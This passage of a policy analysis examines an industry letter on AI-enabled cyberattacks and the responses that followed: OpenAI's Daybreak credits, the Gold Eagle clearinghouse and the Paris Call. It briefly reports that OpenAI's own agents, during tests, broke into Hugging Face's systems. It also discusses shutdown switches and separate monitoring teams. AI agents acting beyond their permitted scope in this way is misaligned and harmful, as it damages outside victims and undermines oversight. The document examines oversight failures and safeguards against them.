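Smith warns buyers that "the warning and the pitch arrived in the same envelope", but considers the diagnosis correct and doesn't think the signers acted in bad faith. Gallagher follows the arsonist remark with "Yet the core point remains". Both are right that a company can profit from a true warning, and the Center for Internet Security is a good example. According to flyingpenguin, it lost federal funding for its threat-sharing service in September 2025, so the letter's call for public money is partly a request to fund the center itself. The public hospitals and utilities that use the service still need the help.

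The critics have interests too, so dismissing everyone with something to gain would leave few people to listen to. Gallagher concludes that automated repair is the only workable answer, and Viakoo sells it. Flyingpenguin recommends Wirken, an open-source gateway for AI agents, as the alternative to the signers' products.

A conflict of interest makes a signature weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose a security vendor has a 90% chance of signing if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't. A reader who thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should raise that to only about 53% after seeing the vendor's name. If a bank has a 30% chance of signing if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, the same reader should go from 50% to 75% after seeing the bank's name. These numbers are invented, but they show why the roughly 20 financial companies that signed matter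 more than the longer list of vendors. Still, the financial companies gave up nothing by signing, and Mastercard itself sells security.

For the same reason, rivals signing together is a weaker defence of the letter than it sounds. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but both gain if governments and companies spend more on AI for defence. The reasons that signers published are only a little more helpful. Frank can point to free software and training materials that SpecterOps had already released. Its commitments to strengthen its own defences, help others and share what it learns have no dates or amounts either. Peterson's post for Sophos mainly restates the company's values.

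None of this affects claims that people can check without trusting the signers. Five American agencies, which have nothing to sell, described the AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, and a British government institute measured how far open-weight models lag. The charge doesn't weaken the advice about patches, permissions and passwords either. McFarlane, who is suspicious of the whole proposal, wants much the same basics in place before governments pay for AI: controllers off the public internet, secure remote access, separated networks and backups.

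The signers give no evidence for their prediction that attacks will become "far more widespread" within months, though they could have given some. Zurich, an insurer, and Marsh, an insurance broker, presumably have records of what attacks cost their clients, and flyingpenguin lists several other signers that have suffered serious breaches. The claim that defenders need more access to frontier models also deserves caution, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell that access and cheaper models can already do much of the work.

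Self-interest explains what the letter leaves out better than what it includes. There is a respectable argument against asking laboratories to delay releases, but the signers don't make it. Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, told Alger that keeping offensive AI away from attackers won't work for long once comparable models are widely available. If only the American developers paused, open-weight models would catch up and the defenders' window would shrink. The signers also don't mention that OpenAI had said in August that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

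The letter also proposes no rules for the kind of tests that had gone wrong that summer. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint listed some to Alger: an independent review before the test, technical barriers that keep the model within agreed limits, monitoring by a separate team, mandatory reporting, and a liability arrangement that doesn't leave an outside victim bearing the risk. The AI companies would have had to spend time and money following those rules, whereas most of the letter's requests would fall on others.

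## What have companies and governments done?

A week after publishing the letter, OpenAI pledged $1 billion in help for defenders over six months, but there is little public evidence of results. By early December, halfway through that period, no published figure showed how much of the help defenders had used. Gold Eagle, the main US government scheme, is a clearinghouse for software flaws. It opened six weeks before the letter and can't require anyone to fix the flaws. In November, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, which covers AI developers' own conduct, a subject the letter mostly omits.

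### A billion dollars in six months

Brockman announced the pledge to 300 security leaders at OpenAI's headquarters on 3 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. The programme, called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, began in the United States. OpenAI said it would extend the programme to partner countries within weeks.

OpenAI gives priority to operators of essential services, such as water systems and the electric grid. It also lists state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with few security resources. The list doesn't mention hospitals, the first service the letter names as at risk, but many American hospitals would qualify as nonprofits, and OpenAI mentions health systems later in the announcement.

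Applicants for OpenAI's credits describe what their organisation protects and how the credits would help it find and fix flaws. The form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding, access to a model or an answer by any particular date. Those terms are normal for a grant, but OpenAI wants the whole sum used by early March 2027, so a utility that waits two months for a decision would lose a third of the period.

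It isn't clear what the $1 billion includes. OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidised access to Daybreak, and in another as also covering training, technical help and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* follows the first description, calling the sum credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in free credits, a thousandth of the new pledge, to the states and utilities affected by the summer's attacks on water systems.

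A pilot with MS-ISAC is the part of the programme closest to what the letter asks for, because it provides people as well as software. Staff from public bodies and water systems get guided training and hands-on help with checking and ranking the models' findings and coordinating repairs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months, though the length isn't in OpenAI's announcement. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, said the pilot would "explore how AI can help". Starting with a small trial is sensible, but most of MS-ISAC's thousands of members will have to wait for its results.

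OpenAI also held a meeting for utilities that week. Participants came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half of the American population. Help Net Security pointed out that this figure measures attendance at a meeting. A few big-city utilities can account for tens of millions of people, while a small town with one overworked technician adds almost nothing.

### Credits, cash and staff

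Credits let an organisation use a company's product up to a certain value. They are worth less to most recipients than the same amount in cash, because they can buy only one thing. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI divided the whole billion equally among them and gave nothing to anyone else, each would receive $20,000. Here is what a small utility might do with that sum in three different forms, assuming that a contractor costs $100 an hour:

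| Form of help | What the utility could do | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 in credits | Have a model review settings, logs and any code it owns, and draft fixes | Someone to install the fixes, and any new equipment |
| $20,000 in cash | Buy a firewall and some of a contractor's time, or pay for a cheaper model | Access to restricted models, which requires approval |
| $20,000 of staff time | Get 200 hours of help installing patches, changing passwords and disconnecting controllers | Anyone to keep the work up afterwards |

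Many of the controllers in the July attacks were connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall. A model could have spotted this in a list of the utility's equipment, but somebody would still have had to drive out and fix it. Axios notes that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

Credits also cost the giver less than their face value. Suppose OpenAI spends 40 cents on computing for each dollar it charges. A billion dollars in credits would then cost it $400 million if defenders used them all, and less if they didn't. "Subsidised" may also mean that the recipient pays part of the bill. If OpenAI covered half, a utility would have to spend $20,000 of its own money to use a $20,000 subsidy. The announcement doesn't specify what share OpenAI will cover. A utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may well become a paying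 customer when the credits run out.

There is still a good case for credits. OpenAI can issue them immediately, without setting up a body to distribute grants, and they come with access to model settings that the public can't buy. They are most valuable to organisations with a lot of their own code, such as open-source projects, banks and state governments.

Small utilities may find it hard to spend what they are given. At the price Anthropic charges for text written by Mythos 5.2, $20,000 would pay for 500 million tokens, the length of several thousand books. An agent would use most of those tokens in its own reasoning, but a technician with one free afternoon a week couldn't act on even a small part of the results. OpenAI could meet its six-month target most quickly by favouring larger organisations, which can use more. So if it publishes a total, the breakdown by type of recipient will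 matter more than whether the figure reaches $1 billion.

### Discounts for government offices

A week after the pledge, OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue to American government bodies at half price. The offer was part of a much larger sales agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. According to OpenAI, the agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Usage costs half the normal price, and state, local and tribal governments get the same terms. About 23 million public employees are eligible.

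Most of this has nothing to do with cyber defence. OpenAI's examples include reviewing public-health literature and digitising tax forms in Georgia. Some of it could add to the security work, since each office that adopts AI tools has new accounts and permissions to protect. Automatic approval for Blue is the useful part for defenders, because a county's security team no longer has to argue that its work is important enough. The team still has to pay half the bill unless it wins credits.

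### Other companies

The letter's signatories ask security companies to make AI-powered defence usable for critical infrastructure. On the day of the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* names Cisco and Okta among the companies involved and says partners can build the models into their products or run the service for the customer. A managed service could suit a water utility well, because the supplier's staff would do the work. But OpenAI describes the partner network as serving "enterprise defenders", which usually means large companies, and the number of products doesn't show how many utilities can afford one.

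Several signers were doing what the letter recommends before it came out. In March, Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) presented a report on a pilot that the company ran with the Cyber Readiness Institute and a research centre to give water utilities practical help. In June, OpenAI was working with the security company Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix reported flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* lists curl, Go and Python among more than 30 projects that had agreed to take part. Mastercard was also blocking payments to scam shops before the letter.

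Other signers have since done things that fit the letter's requests. Anthropic released its scanner for open-source maintainers in October and invited security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2 in November. Microsoft's monthly releases of fixes grew much larger, and Google published its findings on how attackers use newly disclosed flaws. All three were doing similar work earlier in the year, so they might well have done this without signing the letter. There would be stronger evidence that the letter had an effect if a bank or a manufacturer, with no security product to sell, began helping its smaller suppliers and published the results.

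### The June order and Gold Eagle

The American government had its own plan for flaws found by AI before the letter appeared. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a clearinghouse to coordinate work on these flaws. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and CISA run it with companies and open-source groups.

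Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-powered vulnerability coordination and remediation platform takes flight* explains that the order gives the clearinghouse three jobs: to keep organisations from getting in each other's way as they scan software, to find and confirm flaws, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

A bank, an AI company and a federal agency might all scan the same open-source component in the water utility's pump program and send the same volunteer three reports of one flaw. If they all used Gold Eagle, one could scan the component while the others worked on something else. The clearinghouse would then check the finding and rank it against the others in the queue. A flaw that lets strangers into pumps across the country should rank above one that crashes an obscure program. Finally, the clearinghouse would send the details to whoever maintains the component and tell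 operators what to do until a patch is ready.

This could save a lot of wasted effort, since duplicates and inflated severity ratings are two of the maintainers' main problems with AI-written reports. But under Gold Eagle, volunteers still have to find the time to do the work. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley, also describes other federal, state and private initiatives starting at the same time. If companies report to different initiatives, some of the duplication will return.

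### Why the clearinghouse can't order repairs

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't by itself impose a new legal duty on a private company. That generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. The White House says Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes industry's part as voluntary. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch a flaw by a certain date, but it has no such general power over a software maker or a town's water utility. Even if Gold Eagle ranked the pump flaw first in the country, it would still have to wait for both of them to act.

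Banks may come under more pressure than other companies to act on Gold Eagle's warnings. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) says regulators could eventually mention Gold Eagle in their guidance on how banks should manage security flaws. A bank that ignored a warning might then have to explain why to its regulator. Most water utilities have no regulator that examines them as closely.

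Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and companies that join must trust it with information that would be very useful to an attacker. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the scheme's success depends on that trust. Consumer Finance Monitor noted that at launch the White House hadn't explained how companies would join or how it would protect details of unpatched flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* says it didn't name its partners. The clearinghouse's members include the director of the National Security Agency, which helps to defend American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. Unpatched flaws are valuable for that work, so companies with customers abroad have a reason to hesitate before sharing them.

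The membership also represents some sectors better than others. The Treasury works closely with banks, but Steptoe's list doesn't include the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads on water security, or the health department, which leads on hospital security. Water and hospitals are the letter's main concerns, and they have some representation through CISA, which deals with both sectors.

CISA also has fewer people to do this work. It lost roughly a thousand employees in 2025, about a third of its staff, and MS-ISAC lost its federal funding the same year. The number of recorded flaws then more than doubled. Better software may let a smaller agency sort more reports, but calling a utility or visiting a plant still takes people. The letter asks governments to fund cyber defence, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act". The cuts came before the letter, but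 they leave the government further from what the signers want.

The White House said Gold Eagle had begun collecting and ranking flaws by its launch, but gave no numbers. Three figures would be enough to judge Gold Eagle: how many flaws it has accepted, how many of those have a patch, and how many of the affected systems have installed it.

Naz Durakoğlu, who leads the Democratic staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in September that both parties broadly agree that operators of critical infrastructure should adopt defensive AI. But Durakoğlu added that they still disagree about regulation, which would be needed to turn Gold Eagle's rankings into deadlines.

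### Ukraine and Europe

On 23 September, OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, said staff have to pick out what matters from "thousands and thousands of these logs" (Derek Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*). He wants AI to help them work faster, not replace them. Ukraine also plans to use AI to review code, list the systems it runs and check whether suspected flaws are real.

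The same article says OpenAI pledged over $1 billion in subsidised tokens to support the Ukrainian agreement. This is most likely the global pledge of 3 September rather than a new one, because the sum is the same and OpenAI had already said it would extend the programme to partner countries.

Ukraine gets the service free, with access to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report cited in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had launched a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, three weeks earlier. *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (Irish Times, 2026) had summarised the letter as asking AI companies to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models. The offer falls short of that standard, but the letter's actual request is for "responsible model access", which is much easier to satisfy. Sol is probably good enough for sorting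 logs and reviewing old software, which make up much of what Ukraine has planned.

The clearest result in Europe comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Stan reports that ENISA used OpenAI's models to find flaws in software that EU institutions share, and that all of them have since been fixed, according to OpenAI. The example is small and relies on the supplier's account, but it includes both finding the flaws and fixing them. Defenders in France, Germany and Poland also use the models. The EU's main contribution is still its laws, which it passed before the letter. Britain's main contribution has been to measure the danger through its AI Security Institute, which also tested open-weight models before the letter.

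### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris at which governments and AI companies agreed to the declaration published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Some 50 people joined, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Official lists of who signed don't match:

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
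|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The three extra governments probably joined overnight, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the declaration was open to new signatures. The missing company is harder to explain, but its omission may be a clerical mistake. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification", but the Canadian version leaves out "verification".

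At least four of the companies that signed the Paris Call had also signed the August letter: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google had signed the letter but didn't sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta, China and the United States didn't sign the Call either, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helps run Gold Eagle, took part in the talks. China's absence matters particularly for cyber defence because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers.

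The declaration makes kinds of promises that the letter does not. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for testing models, with particular attention to loss of control and to misuse in areas such as cyberattacks. They will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

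These commitments address the summer's failures far more directly than the letter does, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the worst one. OpenAI could have stopped its tests after the first alert in June, but its staff saw no need. A shutdown switch helps only if someone is willing to use it, and the declaration doesn't set a level of risk at which developers must shut a system down.

The promise to share warnings might have helped more. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to work out that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had been able to send the details to every large AI developer as soon as it removed the intruder, OpenAI might have realised this sooner. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, as published by Government.nl (2026), the signers recognise the value of telling each other quickly about serious cyber incidents and failures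 to control AI, but they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration's wording on outside testing is also loose. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves the decision largely to them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also offers no money or staff to hospitals and water utilities, so it complements the letter but does not meet the letter's main requests.

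### Requests and results

Most of the results published since August are counts of products, approvals or pledges, and few use the letter's own measures of progress, such as organisations protected or fixes that work. The table includes some work that began before the letter, because it fits what the signers asked for.

| The letter's request | Action so far | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation: fix the worst flaws and check the repairs | OpenAI's internal clean-up (before the letter); Microsoft's larger monthly releases | About 3,500 Microsoft fixes from September to November; no count of customers who installed them |
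| Security companies: make AI defence usable for critical infrastructure | Products and services built on Daybreak | More than 35 announced; no count of utilities using them |
| Security companies and AI developers: give hands-on help | MS-ISAC pilot; Microsoft's water pilot (before the letter) | Size of the MS-ISAC group undisclosed |
| Governments: share warnings and rank the worst risks | Gold Eagle (before the letter); Paris Call | No totals in Gold Eagle's launch statement |
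| Governments: fund essential services | CISA's staff and MS-ISAC's federal funding both cut in 2025 | About a third of CISA's staff gone |
| Governments: speed up trusted access | Blue for all verified US government bodies; access for Ukraine and ENISA | ENISA's flaws all fixed, according to OpenAI |
| AI developers: provide models and significant funding | OpenAI's $1 billion pledge; applications for Mythos 5.2 | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in Daybreak by 3 September; no public total for credits used |
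| AI developers: report flaws privately and help fix them | Anthropic's open-source scanning; Patch the Planet (both before the letter) | 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported fixed by 2 November |
| AI developers: share good monitoring practice and threat assessments | Paris Call promises on testing and alerts | No deadlines set |
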